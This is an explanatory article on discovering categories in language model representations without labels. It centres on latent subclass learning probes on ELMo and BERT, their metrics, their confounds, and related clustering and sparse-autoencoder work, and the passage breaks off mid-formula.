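| Position | Labels shuffled within each position | Other differences between texts, such as how easy a question is |
| Structure already present in the input | A probe on averaged word vectors; an untrained network | Averages miss word order; neither check shows whether the model uses the property |
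| Pooling of faint features | A probe limited to a few directions; a smaller training set | A strong confound; both may also hide a property that is really there |

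## How are categories discovered without their labels, and what did this find?

Michael and colleagues call their method latent subclass learning (LSL) because the probe sorts the "yes" cases of a yes/no task into classes that it forms itself. They trained LSL probes to distinguish named entities (here including dates and amounts) from other noun phrases. The classes formed on ELMo's representations picked out people well, and those formed on BERT's picked out dates fairly well. Neither set of classes picked out events, laws or languages.

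The checks on supervised probes test for other explanations of a probe's results after it has trained on the labels. An LSL probe is never trained on those labels, so it can't memorise which words are persons and which are dates.

### A yes/no probe with hidden classes

An ordinary yes/no probe computes one score *s* for each phrase, and the sigmoid function σ(*s*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) turns it into a probability. An LSL probe computes *N* scores, one for each hidden class, and combines them:

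P(yes) = σ(log Σ exp(*Wᵢx*)), summed over *i* from 1 to *N*.

Here *x* is the vector that the probe's earlier layers compute from the phrase's representation, and *Wᵢ* contains the weights for class *i*. Michael and colleagues used 32 classes, all of which count as "yes". "No" is one more class, with a score fixed at 0. The formula applies softmax to all 33 scores and adds up the probabilities of the 32 "yes" classes.

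Suppose there are only three hidden classes, and a phrase gets scores of 2, −1 and 0 for them. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 0.37 and 1.00, which add up to 8.76. The fixed score of 0 for "no" adds another 1, so P(yes) is 8.76 / 9.76, or about 0.90. Class 1 has 7.39 / 8.76 of the "yes" total, or about 84 percent. Class 2 has about 4 percent and class 3 about 11 percent, so the phrase goes into class 1.

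P(yes) would still be 0.90 if the same three scores belonged to different classes, so the label affects only the total and doesn't indicate which class should score highest. When the phrase is an entity, a training step raises each class's score in proportion to its current share, so class 1's score rises about 20 times as much as class 2's. A class that starts slightly ahead on a group of similar phrases tends to take over that group, and possibly most of the others too.

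Michael and colleagues took their entities from OntoNotes, a collection of human-annotated English text, and added random noun phrases that don't name an entity. They kept the encoder frozen. The probe used only the yes/no labels to learn how much weight to give each encoder layer, how to average a phrase's tokens into one vector, and the weights of a hidden layer. To limit what the probe could learn by itself, they used the smallest hidden layer that reached at least 97 percent of the best yes/no accuracy.

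### Many classes overall, one class per phrase

The yes/no task doesn't require more than one class, so Michael and colleagues added two penalties to the training objective. Both use entropy, *H*, which is zero when one class has all the weight and reaches its maximum, log *N*, when the weight is spread evenly across all *N* classes.

- The batch penalty is log *N* − *H*(average class shares in a batch of phrases). It is low when the probe uses many classes overall.
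- The instance penalty is the average of *H*(class shares of one phrase). It is low when each phrase clearly belongs to one class.

An example with two phrases and two classes shows why both are necessary. The penalties here are in bits.

| Class shares of phrase 1 | Class shares of phrase 2 | Batch penalty | Instance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 0 | 1 |
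| 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 0 | 0 |

With only the instance penalty, the probe can put every phrase in one class, and with only the batch penalty, it can spread each phrase evenly over all the classes. It satisfies both penalties only in the last row, where it separates the phrases.

Michael and colleagues gave the two penalties the same weight, 1.5. Minimising their sum is then equivalent to maximising the mutual information between phrases and classes, which can't exceed 5 bits with 32 classes.

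The penalties don't depend on what the classes represent. Sorting phrases into people, dates and places would incur the same penalties as sorting them into short, medium and long, provided both sets of classes were equally even and clear-cut. The classes that emerge depend on which distinctions a small probe can easily draw from the representations while still answering the yes/no question. Michael and colleagues therefore take a match with known categories as a sign that those categories are salient.

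### Measuring agreement with known categories

The discovered classes have no names, so nobody can count how often the probe got the category right. Michael and colleagues instead used two measures that compare groupings directly, and applied them only to the "yes" cases.

The first measure is B-cubed, which computes precision and recall for each item. An item's precision is the share of its discovered class that belongs to its known category. Its recall is the share of its known category that is in its discovered class. The overall precision *P* and recall *R* are averages over all items, and F1 combines them as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

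For example, given three people and two dates, the probe puts all three people and one date in class A and the other date in class B.

| Item | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three persons | 3/4 | 3/3 |
| The date in class A | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| The date in class B | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| Average over the five items | 0.70 | 0.80 |

F1 is therefore 0.75. Averaging over one category at a time gives an F1 of 0.86 for PERSON and 0.56 for DATE.

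B-cubed somewhat inflates scores because it counts each item as correctly grouped with itself, as van Heusden, Kamps and Marx (2022) point out in *BCubed Revisited*. Their corrected version doesn't count these self-matches, which lowers both precision and recall in the example to 0.60. The difference shrinks as groups get larger, so it probably matters little for categories with hundreds of phrases.

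The second measure, normalised pointwise mutual information (nPMI), shows whether two known categories tend to end up in the same discovered class. For categories *a* and *b*, it is

nPMI(*a*, *b*) = log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))] / −log P(*a*, *b*).

The score is 0 if two categories share classes as often as chance would predict, and −1 if they never share a class. A category compared with itself scores 1 if its members share classes only with one another.

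One way to compute P(*a*, *b*) is to draw an item at random and then draw a second from the same class, possibly getting the same item. In the example, the chance of drawing a person and then a date is 4/5 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.15. Independent draws from all five items would give 3/5 × 2/5 = 0.24. The nPMI is −0.25, so the classes separate persons from dates better than chance, but far from perfectly.

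Two more measures describe the classes without using known categories. Diversity is the effective number of classes, e^*H*, where *H* is the entropy of the class sizes. Two classes with 80 and 20 percent of the items have a diversity of 1.65. Uncertainty is the same formula applied to each phrase's class shares, then averaged over all phrases. The phrase with shares of 84, 4 and 11 percent has an uncertainty of about 1.7, and a phrase that belongs entirely to one class has an uncertainty of 1.

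### LSL next to a supervised probe

Michael and colleagues first tested LSL on named entities using BERT-large, with and without each penalty. They also trained a supervised probe on the known categories.

| Probe | F1 | Yes/no accuracy (percent) | Diversity | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.87 | 94 | 8.58 | 1.88 |
| LSL, no penalties | 0.41 | 96 | 2.85 | 1.45 |
| LSL, batch penalty only | 0.27 | 96 | 4.78 | 31.23 |
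| LSL, instance penalty only | 0.23 | 93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LSL, both penalties | 0.48 | 88 | 7.00 | 1.10 |
| Everything in one class | 0.23 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each penalty on its own lowered agreement with the known categories. The instance penalty led to a single class, and the batch penalty spread almost every phrase nearly evenly over all 32 classes. Together they gave seven effective classes, compared with 9.71 for the known categories, but yes/no accuracy fell by 8 points. The known categories had some influence on these results, because Michael and colleagues chose the strength of the penalties using agreement with those categories.

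The scores of 0.87 and 0.48 don't rank the two methods, because the probes had different tasks.

| | Supervised probe | LSL probe |
|---|---|---|
| What the labels supply | The known category of every phrase | Only whether the phrase is an entity |
| What training optimises | The probability of the correct category | The probability of the correct yes/no answer, with many classes overall and one per phrase |
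| What high agreement means | The categories are decodable | The probe formed similar categories by itself, which suggests that they are salient |
| What low agreement means | This probe could not decode the categories from this amount of data | The probe sorted the phrases differently, though the categories may still be decodable |

### People in ELMo, dates in BERT

In the main experiment, Michael and colleagues trained five LSL probes for each encoder and task and kept the one whose classes agreed best with those of the other four. On named entities, F1 was 0.50 for both ELMo and BERT-large, about 40 percent of the way from the score for a single class (0.23) to the supervised probe's score (0.87).

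The same overall score came from different classes. ELMo's representations gave about five effective classes, with a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.66. BERT's gave 7.5, with a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.53. The difference is larger for individual categories:

| Known category | F1, ELMo | F1, BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| PERSON | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| DATE | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| PERCENT | 0.28 | 0.60 |
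| ORG (organisations) | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| EVENT | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| LAW | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| LANGUAGE | 0.01 | 0.01 |

These scores need a baseline too. If the probe put every phrase in one class, a category with a fifth of the phrases would score 0.33. So 0.38 for dates in ELMo may not be much of a match, while 0.81 for people clearly is.

With BERT, the classes tended to mix people with nationalities and with places such as countries and cities. Michael and colleagues suggest that BERT's tokenizer may be partly responsible for this weaker PERSON result, because it splits rare words, including many names, into pieces. They did not test this explanation, and ELMo and BERT also differ in architecture and training data.

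The failure on events, laws and languages has at least two possible explanations. Michael and colleagues suggest that recognising these categories takes specialised knowledge of the world. The categories are probably also rare, and separating a rare category lowers the batch penalty only slightly. Separating a category with 1 percent of the phrases from one with 10 percent lowers the penalty by at most about 0.05 bits, while splitting a category with 30 percent of the phrases in half can lower it by 0.3 bits. An LSL probe may therefore divide a common category before it finds a rare one, even if the rare one stands out in the representations.

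The probes also divided numbers differently from OntoNotes, which separates cardinals ("three") from ordinals ("third"). With both encoders, the probe grouped small cardinals with ordinals and kept larger cardinals apart, with the boundary at around seven. A supervised probe for the known categories could not have shown this, since its output can only be CARDINAL or ORDINAL.

### Grammar and semantic roles

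Michael and colleagues ran LSL on three more tasks, where the "yes" cases were grammatical phrases, pairs of words with a direct grammatical link, or verbs paired with their arguments. Their lexical baseline used only BERT's input vectors, before any layer had added context. Each cell gives F1, then diversity.

| Task | Lexical baseline | ELMo | BERT-large | Diversity of known categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
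| Named entities | 0.26 / 4.33 | 0.50 / 5.07 | 0.50 / 7.50 | 9.71 |
| Phrase types | 0.34 / 1.47 | 0.30 / 10.16 | 0.35 / 7.80 | 7.15 |
| Grammatical links | 0.11 / 1.33 | 0.29 / 11.11 | 0.19 / 11.22 | 22.91 |
| Semantic roles | 0.26 / 2.81 | 0.24 / 22.35 | 0.24 / 18.70 | 8.73 |

On semantic roles, the lexical baseline had a slightly higher F1 than either encoder, and on phrase types it came close to both. But it used few effective classes on these tasks, which makes recall high even if the classes mean little. Its nPMI scores were close to zero on every task, so its classes contained almost no information about the known categories, even on the two tasks where its F1 was similar to the encoders'.

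For phrase types and grammatical links, the evidence comes mostly from broad patterns in nPMI. With BERT, labels for complete clauses tended to share classes, as did labels for question-word phrases such as "in which". Subjects and objects of verbs tended to group together, and punctuation formed its own group. These patterns held across all five runs, but they are much coarser than the known categories.

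A phrase's semantic role is the part it plays in what a verb describes. The known categories came from PropBank, an annotation scheme that numbers a verb's main roles. In "The chef opened the oven", the chef is ARG0, roughly the one who acts, and the oven is ARG1, roughly the thing affected. The exact meaning of each number depends on the verb.

The classes from BERT split these roles finely. ARG0 had a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.17, and ARG1 had a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.09. Low recall with fairly high precision means that the members of a known category are spread over several classes, which contain relatively few members of other categories. Michael and colleagues note that this fine split fits PropBank's verb-specific roles, and that some other annotation schemes also divide roles more finely. They also note that ARG0 usually comes just before the verb and ARG1 just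 after it, which are simpler cues.

The batch penalty rewards splitting, so it could have produced some of the fine classes. It can't be the whole explanation, because the probes formed only 5 to 7.5 effective classes for named entities with the same penalty. But the number of classes is a poor guide to the number of meaningful categories. Coreference has just one known category, pairs of phrases that refer to the same thing, yet the probes formed about 14 to 16 effective classes with the contextual encoders. In a task on relations such as who founded an organisation, they formed only 2 to 4, compared with almost 25 for the known categories.

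Agreement also varied between encoders. On grammatical links, multilingual BERT had the highest F1 of the five contextual encoders, at 0.35, but on named entities it had the lowest, at 0.37.

### The same classifier for training smaller models

In *Subclass Distillation*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2020) developed a similar classifier at about the same time, for another purpose. They wanted to transfer knowledge from a large "teacher" network to a small "student" that learns to imitate the teacher's outputs. A teacher with only two output classes gives the student little information to learn from, so they made the teacher divide each class into subclasses.

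They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of things. They combined the ten kinds into two arbitrary groups of five, with aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer in one group. They trained the teacher only on which group each picture belonged to, but gave it five subclasses for each group. As in LSL, the probability of a group was the sum of the probabilities of its subclasses.

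Müller and colleagues then paired each subclass with one of the ten original kinds in the way that gave the highest accuracy. With this pairing, 39.3 percent of the pictures were sorted correctly, compared with 20 percent for a teacher that knows the group and guesses the kind within it. Adding a penalty that pushed pictures apart across the subclasses raised the accuracy to 64.6 percent. Most of the remaining errors were among cats, birds and deer.

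The best method at the time that used no labels scored 57.6 percent. The teacher's lead is uncertain, because both results varied by about 5 points and the teacher's came from only three runs.

The experiment supports the idea that a network can form familiar categories from coarse labels, but that it uses all of them only when training encourages it. Müller and colleagues trained the whole network, however, so the subclasses in the pictures may have developed during training on the two groups. In LSL, which is meant to show what an encoder already represents, Michael and colleagues trained a probe on a frozen encoder.

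### Clustering without any task

Plain clustering needs no yes/no labels. An algorithm such as K-means groups representations whose vectors are close together. Distance depends on all the features at once, so the property with the largest differences tends to determine the groups, and the researcher has little control over which property that is.

Clusters of a language model's vectors often reflect mainly the word itself. *Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (2021) grouped uses of the same word to study how its meaning changes. The clusters of raw BERT vectors reflected the word's form, such as singular or plural, more than any other factor the paper measured. This held in English and German and for every combination of layers, and the effect was stronger in lower layers.

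The yes/no task steers LSL towards features relevant to what the researcher wants to study, such as entities or grammar. It does so only loosely, because the two penalties also reward classes unrelated to the yes/no answer. Reshaping the vectors can also improve clustering. *Deep Clustering of Text Representations for Supervision-free Probing of Syntax* (2020) found that K-means worked poorly on the original long vectors, and instead learned a shorter representation and the clusters together.

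In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) took about 5 million words of news text and removed function words, frequent words and words that occurred only once, which left about 210,000. They grouped BERT's representations of these words into 1,000 clusters using hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups. Three people looked at 279 clusters from the final layer, along with the sentences the words came from, and judged 87 percent of the clusters meaningful.

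Some clusters were finer than the usual categories. Baseball players and soccer players formed separate clusters instead of a single one for persons. Decimal numbers formed two clusters, percentages and amounts of money. These two were neighbours in the hierarchy, so merging them gave a general cluster of decimal numbers.

A cluster could count as meaningful just because its words shared a spelling pattern or capital letter, so the 87 percent is less impressive than it sounds. Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 clusters with existing schemes, counting a match if at least 90 percent of a cluster's words had the same label. They found that 30 percent of the clusters matched a part-of-speech tag and 23 percent matched a pattern of capital letters. When they merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broader ones, the share of clusters matching a tag rose to 50 percent.

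This kind of match measures precision but not recall. If nouns were scattered over 200 clusters, each of those clusters could still count as a match. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) divided the representations of CodeBERT, a model trained on program code, into 350 clusters. Of these, 328 matched a syntactic label at the 90 percent threshold, but they covered only half of the labels.

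Sharma and colleagues also removed the most frequent tokens, such as "int" and semicolons, because these tended to dominate the clusters. The match rate may be high partly because a given symbol or keyword in code usually has the same syntactic role. A cluster that was mostly one repeated symbol could match a label without reflecting any wider category.

### Learned lists of concepts

Hierarchical clustering compares every pair of vectors, so it runs out of memory on large datasets. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on Qwen2.5-3B, an open-weight language model. Hierarchical clustering used 229 gigabytes for 200,000 tokens and failed on larger sets. Their own method handled 500,000 tokens in about nine minutes with 2.5 gigabytes, compared with 17.5 for K-means.

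The method learns a list of roughly 400 vectors. A small network transforms each token's representation, and the method replaces the result with the nearest vector on the list. A second small network then predicts the original representation from that vector alone. Training reduces the prediction error and moves each vector on the list towards the average of the tokens assigned to it. Tokens that share a vector form a discovered category.

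The categories discovered in Qwen from news articles included one for names of baseball players and another for football clubs such as Everton and Arsenal. The news data has only one label for sports, and the method did not train on it. But reconstruction error, like distance in plain clustering, counts every feature, so dominant properties probably still have an advantage.

Yu, Garg and colleagues removed the direction of a discovered category from the representation behind a model's answer and measured how much the model's confidence changed, rather than measuring agreement with known categories. Removing directions found by their method caused the largest change in 6 of 9 comparisons with K-means and hierarchical clustering, though often by a small margin. They also used three language models to judge how well the categories fitted the model's answers, and these judgments favored their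 method in 8 of 12 settings.

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) had used a similar list in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, but trained it to predict a higher layer from a lower one. People who saw its categories correctly identified the model's prediction 78 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for people who saw categories from clustering.

Garg and colleagues also removed category directions and then measured a probe's accuracy. For RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, accuracy on film reviews fell by 93 percent, to about 6 percent. For Llama 2 on news articles, it fell by only 1.6 percent. The film reviews were either positive or negative, so 6 percent is far below chance, and removing the direction seems to have reversed the information about sentiment instead of erasing it.

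Both methods put every token in a category, and LSL does the same with every "yes" case. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm that can leave tokens out. They compressed representations from several open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, to 50 dimensions, then looked for dense groups of at least 50 tokens. A median of only 45 percent of tokens belonged to any group. The median fell from about 65 percent in early layers to about 40 percent in later ones.

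A language model then labelled the groups. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 45 percent were syntactic and 46 percent were semantic, while in Qwen3 8B the figures were 53 and 40 percent. Groups that combined the two became more common in later layers.

Many tokens may therefore not belong to any clear category, at least at this group size and after this compression. A method that assigns every token to a category will draw some boundaries where the representations have no natural gap.

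## Why would a match with known categories be strong evidence?

A match between discovered and known categories is strong evidence that a concept is salient if discovery produces such matches often for salient concepts and rarely for others. Michael and colleagues argue that false matches are rare because an LSL probe has to form each category without its label. Their results support this argument fairly well for ELMo's class of people, but the classes for semantic roles could have several other causes.

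### The argument in numbers

How much a result should change someone's mind depends on how likely it is if the claim is true and how likely it is if the claim is false. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which turns the odds before the test into the odds after it:

odds after = odds before × P(result if salient) / P(result if not salient)

As a made-up example, suppose 300 of 1,000 properties are salient in an encoder. A supervised probe succeeds on 99 percent of the salient properties and on 80 percent of the rest, because most of the rest are still decodable. Discovery produces a match for 30 percent of the salient properties and for 2 percent of the rest.

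| Result | Salient properties | Other properties | Probability that the property is salient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Supervised probe succeeds | 297 | 560 | 35% |
| Supervised probe fails | 3 | 140 | 2% |
| Discovery produces a match | 90 | 14 | 87% |
| Discovery produces no match | 210 | 686 | 23% |

A successful probe barely raises the probability that a property is salient, since its likelihood ratio is only 0.99/0.80, or 1.24. The ratio for a match is 0.30/0.02, or 15. A failed probe, however, is stronger evidence against salience than a missing match. The probe almost never fails on a salient property, so its failure nearly rules salience out, whereas discovery misses 70 percent of salient properties.

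This is what Michael and colleagues mean when they describe their test as high in specificity and low in power. But high specificity isn't enough by itself, because the likelihood ratio of a positive result is power / (1 − specificity), so low power weakens positive results too. Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues (2019) raise this objection in *Questioning the "SPIN and SNOUT" rule in clinical testing* to the medical rule of thumb that a positive result on a highly specific test confirms a disease. If discovery had a specificity of 98 percent but found only 2 percent of salient properties, a match would be equally common for salient and other properties, so it would show nothing.

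The probability that a matched property is salient also depends on how common salient properties are to begin with. *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, which treats research as a diagnostic test, notes that true hypotheses are probably rarer in Alzheimer's research than in haemophilia research, where the causes of disease are better understood. Similarly, an encoder trained on news is probably more likely to separate people from other entities than to separate laws. If only 5 percent of properties were salient, a match would raise the probability to 44 percent.

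A supervised probe's false positive rate doesn't have to be 80 percent, either. Zhang and Bowman limited their probe's supervision by using only 1 percent of their labels, and Michael and colleagues present LSL as an extreme version of this approach. Suppose a researcher counts a supervised probe as successful only if it needs very few labels, and this lowers its success rates to 80 percent for salient properties and 10 percent for the rest. Success would then raise the probability of salience to 77 percent, and failure would lower it to 9 percent. The advantage of discovery in the example therefore depends on how easily the supervised probe can succeed.

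### Does it matter that the probe never saw the labels?

Philosophers have long debated whether a theory gains more support from evidence it predicted than from evidence used to build it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the 100th will be heads. Another predicts all 100 tosses in advance, and the first 99 predictions are right. Most people would trust the second person much more about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in 2⁹⁹, so the second person probably has a reliable method.

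An LSL probe is like the forecaster because it sorts the phrases before anyone compares its classes with the known categories. But the forecaster's success shows only that it wasn't luck, and we still don't know what method the forecaster used. Similarly, a probe could produce a class close to a known category by using word order or spelling.

Unlike the person who recites the tosses, a supervised probe has to predict labels on held-out data. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that building a theory to fit known data is a fault only if the method doesn't guard against overfitting. A held-out test guards against it, so the probe's success is a genuine prediction and good evidence that the property is decodable. But it is weak evidence that the property is salient, because the training labels directed the probe to one of many patterns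 in the vectors.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Deborah Mayo's view that a hypothesis passes a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false. For example, a claim about a class's average exam score is calculated entirely from the scores, but it still passes a severe test because a wrong average would not fit them. By this standard, a match with known categories is strong evidence if the probe would probably not have produced it for a concept that isn't salient. The fact that the probe never saw the labels does not by itself make the match strong evidence.

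The 2 percent in the example therefore rests on three premises:

- The known labels played no part in forming the classes.
- The match is better than chance.
- Nothing but the encoder's learned structure forces the split.

If any of them fails, false matches can become more common. If discovery produced a match for 10 percent of the properties that aren't salient, a match would raise the probability to 56 percent instead of 87 percent. At 20 percent, a match would raise it to only 39 percent, and at 30 percent, a match would provide no evidence.

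### Did the known labels play a part?

The known labels influenced the study through the strength of the two penalties. Michael and colleagues tried different settings with BERT-large on named entities and grammatical links, and picked those with the best F1 against the known categories. They used these results to set the penalties in all the main experiments.

This reveals much less than training on the labels would. A choice among 16 settings, for instance, conveys at most 4 bits about the known categories. But even a few bits can have a large effect, as Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020) found in *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, a study of parsers that learn to divide sentences into nested phrases without training on correct divisions. Researchers had often used 1,700 correctly divided sentences to tune such parsers while calling them unsupervised.

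Shi and colleagues compared tuning on all 1,700 correctly divided sentences with tuning on 15 and on none. With 15 sentences, one parser's F1 rose from 39.0 to 51.5 out of 100, while three others gained between 0 and 2.2 points. Using all 1,700 added at most another 0.5. A supervised parser trained and tuned on the same 15 sentences scored only 42.1, so a few labels can sometimes help more through tuning than through training.

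LSL seems less dependent on tuning than the most sensitive of those parsers. On named entities, a probe with no penalties, and so no penalty weights to tune, achieved most of the tuned probe's gain in F1 over using a single class. Tuning is also less of a concern for the result for people in ELMo than for the result for dates in BERT-large, because the tuning used BERT-large, though it did involve the same known categories.

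Michael and colleagues made their other main choices without the detailed labels, for example by keeping the run that agreed best with the others. Shi and colleagues recommend stability across random seeds as one criterion for tuning without labels. Michael and colleagues could have used it to tune the penalties too.

The yes/no labels also contain some information about the known categories. In OntoNotes, named entities include people, dates and percentages, which have little in common. A probe may need to detect names, months and numbers separately to distinguish named entities from other noun phrases. Its classes could then partly reflect which kinds of things the annotators grouped as named entities. The annotators also marked where each phrase begins and ends.

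A classifier's design can also favour the known categories. In the picture experiment, Müller and colleagues allowed five subclasses for each group, which was the number of kinds in it. Their penalty favoured using all the subclasses equally, which matches CIFAR-10, where each kind has the same number of pictures. LSL is less open to this objection because its 32 classes didn't match the number of known categories in any task.

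### Is the match better than chance?

Raw F1 is weak evidence on this question because the word-only baseline did about as well as the encoders on semantic roles and phrase types. On grammatical links, the baseline scored no higher than it would have by putting everything in one class.

An example with four equally common categories shows how misleading F1 can be. The last column gives the nPMI of a category with itself, where 0 is chance level and 1 means no mixing.

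| Discovered classes | Precision | Recall | F1 | nPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one class | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Items sorted at random into four equal classes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Each category divided evenly among ten classes of its own | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1 |

F1 is lowest for the only classes that contain any information about the categories. This matters most for semantic roles, where the encoders' classes had fairly high precision but low recall. nPMI does separate the encoders from the baseline, which scored close to zero. But it has the opposite weakness, because it would also be 1 if every phrase had its own class. That can't happen here, since there are only 32 classes.

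F1 is more useful for individual categories, because the score unrelated classes can get is limited. If a category contains a share *q* of the phrases, unrelated classes have a precision of about *q* for that category and a recall of at most 1, so their F1 can't be much higher than 2*q* / (1 + *q*).

The reported results limit *q*. Putting all the named entities in one class gave an overall precision of 0.13, which equals the sum of the categories' squared shares. The largest category therefore can't contain more than √0.13, or 36 percent, of the phrases, and unrelated classes can't score much above 0.53 on any category. ELMo's 0.81 for people and BERT-large's 0.70 for dates are clearly higher.

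Testing many categories makes a false match more likely. If 20 categories aren't salient and each has an independent 2 percent chance of a match, the chance of at least one match is 33 percent. Michael and colleagues singled out people and dates after seeing the results. Those two scores are too high for chance to be a likely explanation, but weaker matches would need a correction for the number of categories tested, or a second dataset.

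The word-only baseline is also a weaker control than it appears from its near-zero nPMI. Its yes/no accuracy on phrase types, grammatical links and semantic roles was between 46 and 50 percent, which is about chance. Because the probe had not learned the task meant to guide it, its classes don't show what an LSL probe that had learned the task could find in word vectors.

The baseline did learn something on named entities, with 74 percent yes/no accuracy. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, had trained supervised probes of the same basic design. Those probes got an F1 of 91.8 out of 100 for entity types from BERT-large's word vectors alone, and 96.5 with context. Entity types were therefore highly decodable from the word vectors, yet an LSL probe formed classes with almost no information about them. If the argument is right, we should expect this result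 for a property that is decodable but not salient. But this is only one case, and the probe may have trained badly.

### What else could cause the split?

The penalties reward using many classes even if the "yes" cases have no meaningful subdivisions. This may explain why LSL used 14 to 16 classes for coreference, which has only one known category. Michael and colleagues take these classes as a sign that LSL can find fine structure that the annotation lacks. They may be right, but precision is always 1.00 when there is only one known category, so the comparison could not have shown that a split was meaningless. The penalties can't be the only influence on the number of classes, though, since it varied widely between tasks.

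The yes/no task may also have had little influence on some classes. On phrase types, the LSL probes' yes/no accuracy was only 58 percent with ELMo and 61 percent with BERT-large, so those classes may mostly reflect whatever distinctions in the vectors satisfied the penalties. The concern is smaller for named entities, where yes/no accuracy was 83 percent with ELMo and 86 percent with BERT-large.

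Word position is another possible cause. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns in semantic roles partly follow surface cues, such as whether a phrase comes before or after the verb. Specific words also often identify negation and modal verbs such as "can". A probe that sorted phrases by which side of the verb they were on would separate many ARG0s from ARG1s without using information about who did what to whom. The word-only baseline can't rule this out because its vectors contain no information about position.

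A better control would include the neighbouring words. Tenney and colleagues gave a supervised probe ELMo's word vectors for each word and the two words on each side. On average across tasks, this closed 79 percent of the performance gap between using single word vectors and using the full encoder. Giving an LSL probe the same input could show whether nearby words are enough to produce the discovered classes.

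How an encoder splits text into tokens can also affect the classes, as Michael and colleagues suspected for people in BERT. Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, found signs of a similar effect in seven encoders. Like Dalvi and colleagues, they clustered word representations and counted matches at a threshold of 90 percent. Their categories ranged from parts of speech and word meanings to shared strings of letters.

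Between 44 and 50 percent of clusters matched a known category in ordinary and lower-case BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, compared with 66 percent in multilingual BERT and 72 percent in XLM-R, which is also multilingual. Sajjad and colleagues suggest that training on many languages helps an encoder capture more linguistic structure. But they also found that shared strings of letters dominated many of the multilingual models' clusters, which they attribute to tokenizers that split words into smaller pieces. A higher match rate can therefore come partly from how the tokenizer splits words.

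Finally, Michael and colleagues didn't test an untrained encoder. Tenney and colleagues had tested one with supervised probes by replacing all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random matrices. The random layers improved on the word vectors, but the trained weights accounted for more than 70 percent of the full encoder's improvement. The LSL study used the same basic probe design, so this control would have been fairly easy to repeat.

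The omission weakens the claim that the encoder learned a concept more than the claim that the concept is salient. A category could be salient because of the architecture or the input rather than because the encoder learned it. But Michael and colleagues also sum up their results as "ELMo knows people, BERT knows dates", which suggests learning. Méloux and colleagues warn that false discoveries are harder to detect when their effects are large compared with chance but not compared with a randomised network. Neither F1 nor nPMI can detect these without such a network.

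*Latent Topology Induction for Understanding Contextualized Representations* (2022) makes a similar inference from the absence of labels. It notes that supervision may impose the properties that a probe finds, and argues that results from a fully unsupervised method are more intrinsic to the model. Using no labels rules out supervision as the cause of those results, but it doesn't rule out the penalties, word position, tokenisation or the untrained architecture.

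### Do the replies answer these objections?

Michael and colleagues report that the main patterns held in all five runs, which is good evidence that they didn't depend on a lucky random start. It doesn't answer the other objections, because every run used the same penalties, tokenizer, word order and yes/no labels. A probe that relied on word position, for example, would probably do so in every run.

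The baseline's near-zero nPMI is a better reply, at least for named entities. If word vectors alone had been enough for LSL to form a class of people, the baseline's probe could have formed one from them too. The result is weak evidence on the other tasks, because there the baseline's probe never learned to answer the yes/no question.

The claim is also modest, since Michael and colleagues conclude only that a match shows the salience of "these concepts (or similar ones)". ELMo's class of people could therefore support the claim even if it is really a class of personal names. This makes the claim easier to defend but less informative. If a concept based on word position counts as similar to a semantic role, much of the evidence that position explains the split no longer counts against the claim. But the match then gives little reason to think that the encoder represents who did what to whom.

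## Can discovered categories match human concepts when nothing was learned?

Discovered categories can match human concepts even when nothing was learned, if a match only requires that a short description predicts where the category appears. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used an unsupervised method to find features in networks with random weights. In many settings, a language model could describe these features about as accurately as features from trained networks. This shows that a method that uses no labels can still find categories the encoder didn't learn. The result matters for Michael and colleagues' argument because they never ran LSL on an untrained encoder.

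The features in the random networks seem to mostly detect single words, which is a much weaker match to human concepts than ELMo's class of people.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method was a sparse autoencoder (SAE). SAEs are based on the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. It could do this by giving each concept a direction and using only a few directions at a time. An SAE tries to recover these directions from the representations alone.

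Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, use a simple version. For a representation *x*, it computes

*c* = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *M*ᵀ*c*

Each row of *M* is the direction of one feature. The first line measures how far *x* points in each direction, adds a shift *b* and replaces negative values with zero. The results, *c*, are the features' activations. The second line rebuilds *x* by adding up the directions, each multiplied by its activation. Training minimises

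‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *α* Σ *cᵢ*.

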